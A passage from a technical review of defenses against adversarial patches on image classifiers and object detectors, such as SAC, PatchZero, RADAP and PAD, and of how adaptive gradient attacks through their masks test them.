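| LaVAN | Unrestricted pixels, fitted to each image | 54.0% |
| Restricted PGD | Changes each pixel by at most 16/255 | 79.0% |
| IAP | Starts from the original pixels and penalizes visible changes | 89.8% |

An attack succeeded here if the classifier still labeled the image "toaster" after the defense ran. Erasing the object would not normally produce that label, so in most of these cases enough of the patch must have survived the mask. None of the attacks used a real or substitute gradient through watermarking, so the range in success rates from 1.4% to 89.8% comes from the kind of patch alone, with faint patches succeeding most often. However, these patches cover 14% of the image, seven times as much as those in the original main result, and Hayes had already found that the defense weakens as patches grow.

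An attacker can also train a patch to avoid attention. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, did this with Grad-CAM, a coarser saliency method that multiplies a late layer's activations by their average gradients. They added a penalty to the attack's loss for any part of the heatmap that fell on the patch:

loss = cross-entropy for the target class + 0.05 × (share of the heatmap inside the patch)

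On 50,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 8% of the area, an ordinary targeted patch contained 76% of the heatmap. The penalty reduced this to 7%, close to the 8% that an even heatmap would put there. It also lowered the targeted success rate from almost 100% to 78%, but only 3% of images kept their original label. For untargeted patches, the penalty reduced the patch's share of the heatmap from 51% to 3%, with no measurable loss of success.

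Subramanya and colleagues' result contradicts the assumption behind watermarking that a patch which controls the prediction must also dominate the saliency map. However, they did not test watermarking itself, and they attacked Grad-CAM, which is easier to attack than guided backpropagation because its activations vary with the pixels even where the slopes are constant.

Smoothing mostly failed in a different way. Its block threshold and clipping do hide the gradient in places, but Chiang and colleagues broke it by differentiating the formula as written. The BPDA test had discarded this available gradient by substituting the identity. Athalye and colleagues mention that BPDA can also be applied to a differentiable network to get a more useful gradient. Here it seems to have produced a less useful one, and the defense passed a test that sounded strong because it used BPDA.

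Smoothing gave little protection once the attack used the right gradient. Its scores of 14%, 5% and 3% on ImageNet are close to the 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% that Naseer and colleagues measured without any defense for the same three patch sizes, although the attacks and images differed. Smoothing relies on detecting sharp changes between pixels, so it can't stop an attacker who is free to make smooth patches.

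For watermarking, it remains uncertain how much each of the two causes contributed, because the only adaptive attack in the re-test had no gradient through the localizer. The defense's accuracy under that attack, 13% on ImageNet and 15.6% on CIFAR-10, is therefore an upper bound on its robustness. An attack that penalizes saliency inside the patch and replaces the ReLU units with smooth functions would better test whether any of that accuracy is real. Chiang and colleagues did not pursue stronger attacks on either defense and turned to defenses with a mathematical guarantee.

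## Do trained patch segmenters survive an attack through the mask?

Watermarking and smoothing used hand-made rules about what a patch looks like, and both missed patches that didn't fit. Later defenses replaced the rules with a trained segmenter. Defenders can train a segmenter on attacks, but it also helps attackers because it is a differentiable neural network, so only the threshold and the steps after it still need a surrogate. SAC (2021), PatchZero (2022) and RADAP (2023) all use a trained segmenter, and their designers attacked all three through the mask.

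### SAC's covering guarantee

SAC's segmenter is a small U-Net, a common segmentation network. Liu and colleagues first trained it on pre-made patches optimized against the undefended detector, then added what they call self-adversarial training. For each training image, they use PGD to build a new patch that maximizes the segmenter's pixel-by-pixel error, and they train the segmenter to mark that patch. This stage needs no surrogate gradient, because the error depends on the segmenter's probabilities before the threshold. It also doesn't involve the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

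SAC's search for squares, called shape completion, comes with a guarantee:

if d(M̂, M) ≤ γs², the final mask covers the whole patch

Here M̂ is the segmenter's mask, M is the true patch area, s is the patch's side length, and d counts the pixels on which the two masks disagree. The proof is that the true patch is one of the squares the algorithm checks, so the algorithm removes it if it lies within the tolerance γ.

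The guarantee assumes that the patch is a square of a listed size. It also doesn't limit how inaccurate an attacker can make the segmenter's mask, so it doesn't certify any level of robustness.

The search over γ weakens the guarantee further, because it stops at the first tolerance that yields any square. Suppose an attacker with a 100×100 patch gets the segmenter to mark only a 75×75 square in the middle. That mask matches a 75×75 candidate exactly, so the search stops in its first round, at γ = 0.1. The true patch differs from the mask on 4,375 of its 10,000 pixels, a ratio of 0.44, so it would not qualify until the third round. The final mask is the 75×75 square plus a margin of up to three pixels, which leaves about 3,460 patch pixels visible.

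The search does make it harder to hide a patch completely. By the last round, γ has risen to 0.994, and a 2×2 block of marked pixels is enough to remove a 48×48-pixel region. To keep the whole patch visible, an attacker has to keep nearly every pixel below the threshold.

### Why the simplest of three attacks won

Shape completion adds its own thresholds, which determine whether each candidate square is close enough to the segmenter's mask, whether any qualifying square covers a given pixel, and how to merge the results for different sizes. Liu and colleagues' strongest attack used the straight-through estimator at all of these thresholds and at the segmenter's own. It passed the gradient through the mask from the round where the search over γ stopped, without differentiating the search itself.

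Their second attack also sent a gradient through the search. They wrote the result of the search as

A + 1[ΣA/C < 1] · B

where A is the mask from the current round, B is the result of the later rounds, ΣA is the number of pixels in A, and C is the area of the smallest candidate square. The indicator is 1 only when A is empty, and the attack used a straight-through estimator for it.

SAC removes a pixel if at least one qualifying square covers it, which the code checks by counting the qualifying squares. For a 100×100 patch, 10,000 possible squares could cover a given pixel, and a straight-through estimator on the count sends the same gradient to all of them, including those that don't qualify. For the third attack, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a log-sum-exp function, a smooth version of the maximum, which sends the gradient almost entirely to the squares that do qualify.

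They compared the attacks on 200 images from xView, a dataset of overhead photographs, using 48 settings of the γ search and three patch sizes, for 144 comparisons in all. The attack through the search beat the simple one in only 8 of these, by at most 0.9 points of mAP. The log-sum-exp attack did so in 3, by at most 0.3 points. With SAC's final settings, the attack through the search was about even with the simple one, while log-sum-exp left mAP 1.1 to 2.7 points higher.

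It may seem odd that a more complete or more precise surrogate would lose. For the search, a likely reason is that the surrogate describes a trade-off that doesn't exist. Let hⱼ be the estimated effect on the loss of removing pixel j. The straight-through estimator adds the same extra term to every pixel of A:

−(1/C) Σⱼ hⱼBⱼ

This treats each pixel that leaves A as adding a small share of B. In the real search, B has no effect until A is empty. If A holds 10,000 pixels and C is 625, no small change to the patch will empty A, but the surrogate still gives the indicator its full slope. The sum over B also covers at least as many pixels as A contains, so after division by 625 the extra term can be 16 times as large as a typical hⱼ. The simple attack omits this term and models the mask correctly as long as the search stops in the same round.

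For log-sum-exp, Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the attack optimized a slightly different defense because the proxy, which they also used in the forward pass, was inexact. In exact arithmetic, however, the proxy followed by its threshold gives the same mask as the count, so the difference would have to come from rounding or some other detail of the code. Rounding is plausible because the method adds numbers near 10²⁰ for qualifying squares to 1 for each of the others, and ordinary 64-bit numbers are not precise enough to keep the 1s in such a sum.

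A second possible reason is that the proxy discards useful information. A square that narrowly fails to qualify gets almost no gradient, although pushing it over the limit could make SAC erase part of a real object. A very steep sigmoid fails for the same reason. The true slope of a discrete step is zero, so a proxy helps only if its slope reflects how the output would change some distance from the current input. A proxy that copies the step more closely can be worse at this.

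These comparisons were small, and Liu and colleagues tuned the search on the same 200 images to keep mAP high under attack. Such tuning can select a search that catches more patches, or one that is harder for this particular attack to optimize against.

### Where does SAC's robustness come from?

For the main tests, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 images from each dataset and ran every attack three times with the patch in different random places. The scores below are mAP for the Faster R-CNN detector with 100×100 patches.

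| Defense | COCO, clean | COCO, non-adaptive | COCO, adaptive | xView, clean | xView, non-adaptive | xView, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

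SAC lost one point on each dataset when the attack accounted for the defense, while smoothing lost nearly everything it had gained. The attack on smoothing used the identity function as a surrogate for the whole defense. The same surrogate probably misled Naseer and colleagues in their own test, but it worked well here, so it is not always a poor choice against smoothing.

A one-point drop could mean that SAC is robust or that the attack gained little information about the mask. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on partial versions of SAC, and this ablation helps to separate the two explanations.

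| Version | COCO, 100×100 | xView, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on pre-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

Most of SAC's measured robustness on COCO seems to come from self-adversarial training rather than from the missing gradient at the hard threshold. The segmenter in the second row already has that threshold, but the straight-through attack left it only four points above the undefended detector on COCO, so the attack does get through the threshold. Self-adversarial training changes only the network's weights and adds no discrete step, yet it accounts for 21.8 of the 29.6 points that SAC gains on COCO.

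Liu and colleagues describe the defense as applying the threshold to the segmenter's probability, so training can still weaken the gradient indirectly. If it makes the segmenter very confident, the straight-through gradient can round to zero. An attack that applied the identity to the logit instead would rule this out, but they don't report one.

On xView, shape completion contributes 6.7 points and self-adversarial training 4.3. Shape completion contains most of SAC's discrete steps, so the robustness it adds is the most open to doubt. However, the noise in the adaptive patches had a visible structure when shape completion was used, whereas it spread across the whole square without it. Some information about shape completion must therefore have reached the patch, though perhaps not enough for the attack to find the best patch.

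Liu and colleagues also varied the attack's budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. They had trained SAC on patches with ε = 1, which allows any pixel value, and they report that it performs worse on xView at smaller budgets because the patches become hard to see. An attacker with the full budget can also use these faint patches, so the attack at ε = 1 should have done at least as well as the attacks at smaller budgets. If it did worse, it failed to find stronger patches within its budget, and SAC's adaptive scores on xView are too high.

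### PatchZero's two stages of training

Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero's segmenter in two stages. In the first, it learned from patches computed against the downstream model alone, because an untrained segmenter produces nearly random gradients, and an attack that follows them makes poor training examples. Once the segmenter began to detect these patches reliably, the second stage switched to adaptive patches computed against the whole pipeline, with a sigmoid replacing the threshold in the backward pass. Xu and colleagues computed new patches at every training step with the current weights, so the attack adapted as the defense changed.

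They tested the result on ImageNet and on RESISC-45, a set of aerial photographs of 45 types of scene. Patches covered 2% of an ImageNet picture and 9% of a RESISC-45 picture. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that tunes its step size automatically. The last column shows the accuracy when the defense removes exactly the true patch area, which is roughly the best any removal pipeline can do.

| Test | Budget | No defense | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Ground-truth mask |
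|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 1.0 | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 0.3 | 9.4% | 76.8% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| RESISC-45, PGD | 1.0 | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 0.3 | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 87.2% |

The adaptive PGD attack on ImageNet lowered PatchZero's accuracy by 20 points, to 55.5%, so the sigmoid clearly gave the attack a useful gradient. PatchZero's accuracy was still far above the undefended classifier's 14.4%. It recovered about 61% of the accuracy that a perfect mask would have recovered, down from 91% under the non-adaptive attack.

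The PGD and AutoPGD rows are not directly comparable because PGD could change pixels without limit, while AutoPGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3. AutoPGD was still the stronger attack on both undefended classifiers. It was also the stronger adaptive attack on RESISC-45, even though PGD could have made any patch that AutoPGD could. Robust accuracy on RESISC-45 at the full budget is therefore at most about 76.4%, and the 81.2% measured with PGD was too high by at least about five points.

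Xu and colleagues ran both attacks with the same budget of 1.0 on UCF101, a dataset of short videos of human actions. With patches covering 5% of each frame, accuracy was 81.7% under adaptive PGD and 73.3% under adaptive AutoPGD. They tested only 202 videos and ran each attack for 20 steps, but the lower accuracy under AutoPGD suggests that, with the full budget, it would also push the ImageNet score below 55.5%, though they don't report that test.

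Xu and colleagues also give no adaptive score for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a different optimization method, and this omission may matter more. The attack was the weakest of the three against the undefended ImageNet classifier, leaving 49.6% accuracy, but they found its patches harder to defend against, probably because the patches look more like natural image content.

On RESISC-45, Xu and colleagues also measured how well the segmenter found the patch under AutoPGD. Recall, the share of patch pixels it marked, fell only from 99.8% to 98.8% when the attack became adaptive. Precision, the share of marked pixels that belonged to a patch, stayed at 99.1%. Classification accuracy still fell from 85.0% to 76.4%.

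Patches that the segmenter missed completely can't account for most of the drop in accuracy. The patches are equal in size and the segmenter missed 1.2% of all patch pixels, so it can have missed the whole patch in at most 1.2% of the images, but accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Even if every missed pixel was in an image that the classifier newly got wrong, the segmenter would have missed on average only about 14% of the patch in each of those images, which is about 820 pixels, or 1.3% of the picture.

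Xu and colleagues noticed that the pixels the segmenter missed were mostly along the patch border and affected accuracy. These pixels stay visible and keep their direct gradient to the classifier, so an adaptive attack can concentrate on them. A segmenter can therefore have almost perfect recall while the pipeline fails on many more images than that recall suggests, and reporting only mask quality could easily hide the problem.

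PatchZero's second training stage uses the same attack as its test, sigmoid BPDA. The segmenter can lower its loss on the patches this attack finds either by learning to detect every kind of patch or by becoming a network on which the sigmoid's gradient misleads the attack. Xu and colleagues' test would give the same score in both cases. SAC is less exposed to this problem because its self-adversarial training follows the segmenter's true gradient, while its final test uses a surrogate and a different loss. Testing PatchZero with a sigmoid of a different width, or with the straight-through estimator that Xu and colleagues thought weaker, would help tell the two cases apart.

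### RADAP, where the lone segmenter collapsed

In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a segmenter to protect face recognition. They trained it on random, blob-like shapes because an attacker can hide a patch in glasses frames or on a respirator, so the patch may not be square. They also gave errors near a patch's edge extra weight. They made the training patches by attacking the face recognition model alone, so the segmenter never trained on patches designed to evade it.

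The first two accuracy columns below are for the segmenter alone, and the last two are for the segmenter with an added step called split and fill. The face recognition model had to identify 100 people, and the attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of 0.3.

| Patch shape | Segmenter, non-adaptive | Segmenter, adaptive | Split and fill, non-adaptive | Split and fill, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
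| Glasses | 91.39% | 16.45% | 84.72% | 82.85% |
| Sticker | 92.55% | 71.90% | 91.28% | 91.15% |
| Respirator | 87.46% | 4.61% | 83.55% | 81.81% |
| Random rectangles | 92.11% | 61.38% | 89.97% | 89.76% |
| Random blobs | 78.86% | 26.40% | 69.79% | 69.75% |

The segmenter alone performed very well until the attack used a gradient through the mask, which cut accuracy on the respirator patch from 87.46% to 4.61%. This agrees with SAC's ablation on COCO, where the segmenter without self-adversarial training also gave little protection. In both cases, the network had learned to recognize non-adaptive patches and scored well against them, but a basic surrogate was enough to defeat it.

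Liu, Shen and colleagues replaced the threshold with a sigmoid surrogate. As they write it, the sigmoid takes the segmenter's probability as its input. Its slope hardly changes between 0 and 1, so this attack would be almost the same with the identity as the surrogate.

Their remedy, split and fill, divides the 112×112 mask into 64 cells of 14×14 pixels. If the segmenter has marked more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a cell, the defense removes the entire cell, and otherwise it removes nothing there. To keep a cell visible, an attacker has to get the segmenter to leave at least 182 of its pixels unmarked. This makes the attack harder and may explain much of the improvement. Split and fill also lowers accuracy somewhat under the non-adaptive attack, because the defense removes more of the face.

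Split and fill adds a second hard threshold, but Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a surrogate only for the one in the segmenter. If their attack ran split and fill without a surrogate, the gradient through the mask was zero, and the attack lost the information that let it defeat the segmenter alone. Its results should then be close to those of the non-adaptive attack. The two scores are in fact less than two points apart for every shape, and only 0.04 apart for random blobs.

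Liu, Shen and colleagues read this similarity as a sign of robustness. They compare it with the unchanged scores of adversarial training and PatchCleanser, a defense with a mathematical guarantee. They also say that the segmenter by itself suffers from obfuscated gradients and that split and fill reduces the problem. It seems at least as likely that the added threshold made the problem worse, because an attack had just succeeded against the version without it.

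An attacker could get past the second threshold without a second surrogate. A cell contains more than 14 pixels with scores above 0.5 exactly when its 15th-highest score is above 0.5. So the attack can sort the scores in each cell, take the 15th-highest, and apply the threshold once at the end:

```
s = segmenter(x)                       # one score per pixel
for each 14x14 cell:
    q = 15th_highest(s in cell)        # sorting keeps a gradient
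    hard = (q > 0.5)                   # same decision as the defense
    M[cell] = hard + q - constant(q)   # value: hard; slope: q
```

This reproduces the defense's mask exactly, as do the minimum and maximum filters that replace erosion and dilation. Each step sends a gradient to only one pixel per cell, so averaging the 15 or more highest scores in the backward pass might make the attack faster. Without such a test, split and fill's 82.85% and 81.81% are weak evidence.

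### How hard did the attackers try?

All three groups attacked their own defenses, using 200 steps for SAC, 100 for PatchZero's image tests and 100 for RADAP. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of handling SAC's shape completion but tried only one surrogate for the segmenter's threshold, and the other two groups describe only one surrogate each. Liu and colleagues also tested SAC with two other attack methods, DPatch and MIM, and SAC kept more than 40% mAP on COCO. Those methods change how the attack uses a gradient, so they can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

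Some choices in SAC's tests also favored the defense. The patch location was random, whereas a real attacker can choose it. Liu and colleagues found that the black squares left by SAC sometimes led the detector to report a television or a suitcase, and that removing a patch could hide the object behind it. An attacker who picked the location could exploit both problems even if the segmenter found the patch perfectly. The attack also maximized only the detector's loss. An attacker could add a penalty for high segmenter scores, or start from the original pixels, which the segmenter normally doesn't mark as a patch, and make only changes that keep the scores low. SAC's weaker results against faint patches suggest that this starting point is worth trying.

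Research on ordinary segmentation networks gives more reason for caution about SAC's resistance, which Liu and colleagues credited partly to the "inherent robustness" of segmentation models. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that attacks on such models are much harder to optimize than attacks on classifiers, and that existing attacks had made the models look far more robust than they were. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports the same problem for most leading models and concludes that a test needs a diverse set of strong attacks because different models fail against different ones. Both papers study faint changes to the image rather than patches, but a patch attack through a segmenter must solve a similar optimization problem and also mislead a second network.

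Other researchers have tested SAC, with mixed results. Kang and colleagues compared it with their own defense, DIFFender. On Inception-v3, SAC kept 84.2% accuracy against AdvP and 65.2% against LaVAN, and on Swin-S, 92.8% and 84.6%. They list a straight-through estimator only for the attack on DIFFender, so their attack on SAC may have bypassed its segmenter in the backward pass. SAC did much worse against RHDE, an attack that searches for the best position for a realistic sticker. Accuracy on Inception-v3 was 41.0%, compared with 39.8% with no defense.

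The RADAP experiments also tested SAC. Against glasses-shaped patches, its accuracy was 30.76% under the non-adaptive attack and 14.42% under the adaptive one, which is unsurprising for a defense that completes squares. Against random blobs, its accuracy was higher under the adaptive attack (26.29%) than under the non-adaptive one (21.83%), so the attack through the mask was the weaker of the two. An adaptive attacker can always use the non-adaptive patch instead, so 26.29% overstates SAC's robust accuracy.

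Patches can also evade a segmenter by looking unlike its training data. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches and reports that they defeat SAC, possibly because SAC was trained on noise. SAC also did poorly in the adaptive tests of Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, covered a simulated person's shirt and trousers with an adversarial pattern. They optimized the pattern against an undefended Faster R-CNN, with no gradient through any mask. Average precision for detecting people was 0.03% without a defense and 0.43% with SAC. With a harmless random pattern on the clothes, SAC lowered average precision from 88.52% to 48.46%, so it also damaged images that contained no attack. They then printed four sets of adversarial clothes and filmed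 people wearing them, and each set fooled the detector exactly as often with SAC as without it. Clothing falls outside the threat model of one small square, so these results don't contradict SAC's 44.0% on COCO, but they limit that score to the kind of patch SAC was built to find.

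## Is a pipeline robust if nobody can differentiate it?

Trained segmenters like SAC's are differentiable up to the threshold. Other pipelines use histograms, image compression and large general-purpose models, which are much harder to attack with gradients. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues count this difficulty in a defense's favor.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defenses for object detectors, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94 patches and applied each to 1,000 photographs. Most of the patches hide people from the detector. Each patch is universal, meaning the attacker trains one pattern to work on many images.

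Two of the defenses have mathematical guarantees. The table shows the other nine, with their average precision (AP) for detecting people under non-adaptive patches. Without a defense, AP was 30.74%.

| Defense | What it looks for | Mean AP | Adaptive attack in the benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Patches like those it was trained on | 60.88% | Repeated from SAC's own paper | Easily bypassed |
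| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.12% | Patch has to resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
| Adyolo | "Patch" as an extra object class | 63.12% | Defense's output added to the loss | Affected |
| NAPGuard | Patches, including natural-looking ones | 75.94% | Defense's output added to the loss | Affected |
| DIFFender | Regions a diffusion model restores badly | 56.23% | Repeated from its own paper | Less affected than NutNet |
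| NutNet | Regions an autoencoder reconstructs badly | 76.53% | Repeated from its own paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| LGS (local gradients smoothing) | Sharp brightness changes | 71.58% | Smoothness added to the loss | Easily bypassed |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations in the network | 56.71% | Repeated from its own paper | Attack ineffective |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.85% | Repeated from its own paper | Attack ineffective |

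Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses are relatively robust if they use complex or random models, or if they look for properties that all patches share. PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines every region of an image, and they attribute PAD's result to SAM's complexity, which they say makes gradients hard to optimize. They attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness of its diffusion model. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that the randomness of extra diffusion steps helps DiffPAD resist adaptive attacks.

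The attacks in the benchmark were not equally strong, however. The attack on SAC used a gradient through its mask. Zheng and colleagues considered SAM's gradients "non-traceable", so they attacked PAD without a gradient through its mask and only constrained the patch to be consistent with its surroundings. PAD might have done worse than SAC if the attack on it had also used such a gradient.

Universal patches also made this constraint hard to meet, because one pattern can't match both a black coat in one photograph and a striped shirt in the next. An attacker who makes a separate patch for each image can match the surroundings much more closely.

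The verdicts on DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi call for caution for a different reason. These three defenses scored lowest against ordinary patches, below even SAC. An adaptive attack may have lowered their scores only slightly because they had less protection to lose, and a small drop does not mean they scored well under attack.

### Does the cost of an attack count as protection?

An attacker with limited time or skill may give up on a pipeline that is slow and hard to differentiate. Many attackers will reuse a published patch instead of designing one. A defense that stops these attackers is useful, even if an expert could break it.

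An attacker needs to optimize a printed patch only once, while the defender has to run the pipeline on every image. PAD took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, compared with 0.07 seconds for NutNet. Complexity may therefore add more computation for the defender than for the attacker. Anyone whose robustness claim relies on the attacker's limited resources should state those limits, because the usual white-box threat model has none.

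An attacker can also work without the pipeline's gradient. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's scores and estimates a gradient from how they change. It hid the target object in 77.5% of cases, with patches covering a median of 8.3% of the image. These tests did not include removal pipelines, where the attack would have to try changes large enough to alter the mask.

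### Are there cues that a patch cannot drop?

The argument from universal properties is that if every effective patch must have high entropy, then a defense that removes high-entropy regions is robust whether or not anyone can differentiate it.

Some tests do show such a trade-off. *Jedi* tested attack patches whose entropy was limited by merging similar colors, and these patches lost most of their strength. *Jujutsu*, the 2021 defense that fills the hole with a GAN, reports that the attack success rate fell from 99% to an average of 4.9% when the attacker tried to avoid its detector. But each result shows only that one search method found no patch that was both effective and inconspicuous.

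This entropy measures how evenly a region's pixels are spread over the possible values, but it captures little of the pattern they form. A patch of only black and white pixels has an entropy of at most 1 bit per pixel, yet a 42×42 patch of this kind can take 2¹⁷⁶⁴ forms, some of which may well fool a detector.

Wang and colleagues' tests of APEX, the 2026 defense that fills the hole with LaMa, offer some evidence that Jedi works less well against low-entropy patches. Infrared patches that look like QR codes reduced YOLOv3 to 18.43% mAP, and Jedi raised it only to 38.86%. Against AdvPatch, an ordinary printed pattern for hiding people, Jedi raised mAP from 38.51% to 74.92%. The infrared images came from a different dataset, so low entropy may not be the only reason for Jedi's weaker result.

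Faint patches are a more direct counterexample. Dutta and Zhang report that their IAP attack had high success rates against all six defenses they tested, including Jedi, Jujutsu and DIFFender. IAP succeeded 100% of the time against SAC, while the best of the other attacks reached 11.6%. Its patches are large and fitted to individual images, so a universal patch might still face the trade-off that Jedi and Jujutsu rely on.

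### What would a gradient attack on PAD need?

PAD requires no training on patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, assume that a patch has little to do with the scene around it and has a different image quality. The defense works in six steps:

1. It slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbors. Mutual information measures how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in the other.
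2. It recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality levels and measures how much each pixel changes.
3. It rescales the two heat maps, averages them, and sets everything below the 80th percentile to zero.
4. It cleans up the result with erosion and dilation.
5. It runs SAM on the image and keeps every segment that has more than half its area in the remaining hot region.
6. It fills those segments with black.

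No gradient attack on PAD seems to have been published, but most of these steps need little or no special treatment.

Computing mutual information involves counting pixel values, and small changes to those values don't change the counts. The attacker can use the real counts in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, count each pixel partly toward neighboring values.

In the recompression step, the usual surrogate for rounding, a straight-through estimator, would remove a useful gradient that already exists. JPEG rounds each frequency coefficient to a multiple of some step size. If a coefficient is 13 and the step size is 10, it becomes 10, with a squared error of 9. The true derivative of this error is 2 × (13 − 10) = 6, so lowering the coefficient reduces the error. A straight-through estimator treats the rounded value as changing at the same rate as the original, so the difference stays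 at 3 and the derivative is 0.

PAD's percentile cutoff and overlap rule depend only on the order of the heat values. More than half of a segment is above the cutoff exactly when its median is, so apart from the cleanup, PAD removes a segment if its median heat exceeds the 80th percentile of the whole image. Sorting passes a gradient to the pixels that determine the median and the percentile.

That leaves SAM. It is a neural network with public weights, so it does have gradients, although selecting its final set of outlines involves discrete choices. But an attack can do without a gradient through SAM. It can run SAM in the forward pass and treat the outlines as constant in the backward pass:

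```
defend(x):
    heat = fuse(mutual_information(x), recompression_error(x))
    s = heat - percentile(heat, 80)
    s = open_close_open(s) / 255          # minimum and maximum filters
    M = 0
    for each segment m in constant(SAM(x)):
        q = median(s inside m)            # lower median if even
        M[m] = max(M[m], (q > 0) + q - constant(q))
    return x * (1 - M)
```

This attack would lower the heat of the segment that contains the patch, or raise the heat of a segment that contains part of a real object. It would not learn to change SAM's outlines, though doing so could help the attacker. Suppose the patch covers 1,000 pixels and SAM outlines it together with 2,000 pixels of shirt. Even if the whole patch is hot, it makes up only a third of the segment, so PAD leaves it in place. An attacker could make this more likely by blurring the patch's outer edge into the shirt.

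The attack would be slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues measured about five seconds per image for PAD on one A6000 graphics card. At that speed, the forward passes for 200 steps on all 288 INRIA test images would take 80 hours. Researchers have already used much more computing time than this to attack diffusion purifiers.

### Does PAD detect what it is meant to detect?

PAD's formula for mutual information raises another doubt. A patch unrelated to its surroundings should have low mutual information with them. But the published formula defines the heat value as the average mutual information, and PAD removes the hottest regions, so it would remove the regions where mutual information is highest.

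This could still work, because estimates from small windows are biased. Two 8×8 windows of independent random noise with 256 gray levels have a true mutual information of zero. But with only 64 pairs of pixels, nearly every pair of values occurs just once, so each value in one window seems to predict its partner in the other. The estimate is about 5.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6, while two windows on a plain wall give 0.

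Computed with the published formula, this heat map would respond mainly to noise and texture. If the code follows that formula, an attacker could lower the heat by using fewer distinct pixel values, without making the patch fit the scene. The benchmark's attack made the patch consistent with its surroundings, so it may have changed the wrong property.

PAD's failures on road scenes fit this reading. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on high-resolution driving images, using a patch trained on YOLOv2 without accounting for any defense. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. By the paper's measure, PAD raised the attack's success rate from 38.37% to 50.68% on KITTI and from 43.12% to 48.40% on A2D2. On two other driving datasets, PAD lowered the success rate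 by about three and six percentage points.

The paper attributes PAD's better result on INRIA to training on that dataset, but PAD has no training stage. Patch size is a more likely reason. PAD keeps the hottest fifth of every image, and a small patch in a busy street competes with far more texture for inclusion in that fifth. Whatever the cause, PAD can fail badly without any adaptive attack, so its benchmark result doesn't carry over to every kind of image.

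### Why does SAC hold in one test and fail in another?

Liu and colleagues found that their adaptive attack lowered SAC's score by only one point, while Zheng and colleagues describe SAC in their benchmark as easily bypassed by what should be the same attack. The two tests differ in several ways. Liu and colleagues fitted a square noise patch to each image and measured detection of all object classes, mainly with Faster R-CNN. Zheng and colleagues used universal patches that hide people, and tested many detectors.

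The type of patch seems to matter most, because SAC often fails on unfamiliar patches even when nobody has adapted them. Jing and colleagues counted how often a defense covered at least half of a patch. SAC did so for every noisy square from DPatch, an early attack on object detectors, but for only 34% to 38% of printable patches. For five of six natural-looking patches, it did so less than 2% of the time.

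*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced NutNet, also reports an adaptive attack on SAC that reduced YOLOv3's AP to 43.7%. The paper concludes that conventional segmenters are not resilient enough against adaptive attacks. But ordinary patches had already reduced AP under SAC from 96.1% on clean images to between 45.6% and 48.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from the unfamiliar patch, and adapting it lowered AP by only another two to four points.

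More varied training helps. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, its AP on two kinds of patches outside the training set rose from 4.17% to 71.29% and from 34.27% to 64.47%. These attacks were not adaptive, though, and retraining doesn't always cover new patterns. In a driving simulator, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained both SAC and PatchZero, which then removed noisy patches perfectly but missed a mosaic pattern designed to blend into the environment.

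The two verdicts on SAC are therefore compatible. Self-adversarial training taught SAC to resist evasion by noisy squares, the same kind of patch Liu and colleagues tested it on. The same attack may find regions that the segmenter never learned to mark if it starts from another kind of patch. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the attack on both kinds of patch with the same images and detector.

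### Adding a penalty instead of a gradient

Several newer defenses are tested with attacks that avoid differentiating the mask by adding a penalty to the loss. The attack optimizes the patch to fool the unprotected detector and to reduce whatever the defense measures. This is reasonable because, if the patch stays below the defense's threshold, the pipeline removes nothing and the whole patch reaches the detector. But the penalty has to match what the defense measures and be weighted correctly.

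NutNet's autoencoder learns to reconstruct only clean images, and the defense grays out regions that it reconstructs badly. Its designers said that an attacker could not optimize through the mask directly because it is non-differentiable. They didn't try a surrogate. Instead, they minimized

detector attack loss + α × reconstruction error

and tested a small and a large value of α. The table shows AP for YOLOv3.

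| Patch | Without NutNet | With NutNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 83.7% |
| Adaptive, small α | 42.9% | 76.9% |
| Adaptive, large α | 63.0% | 80.5% |

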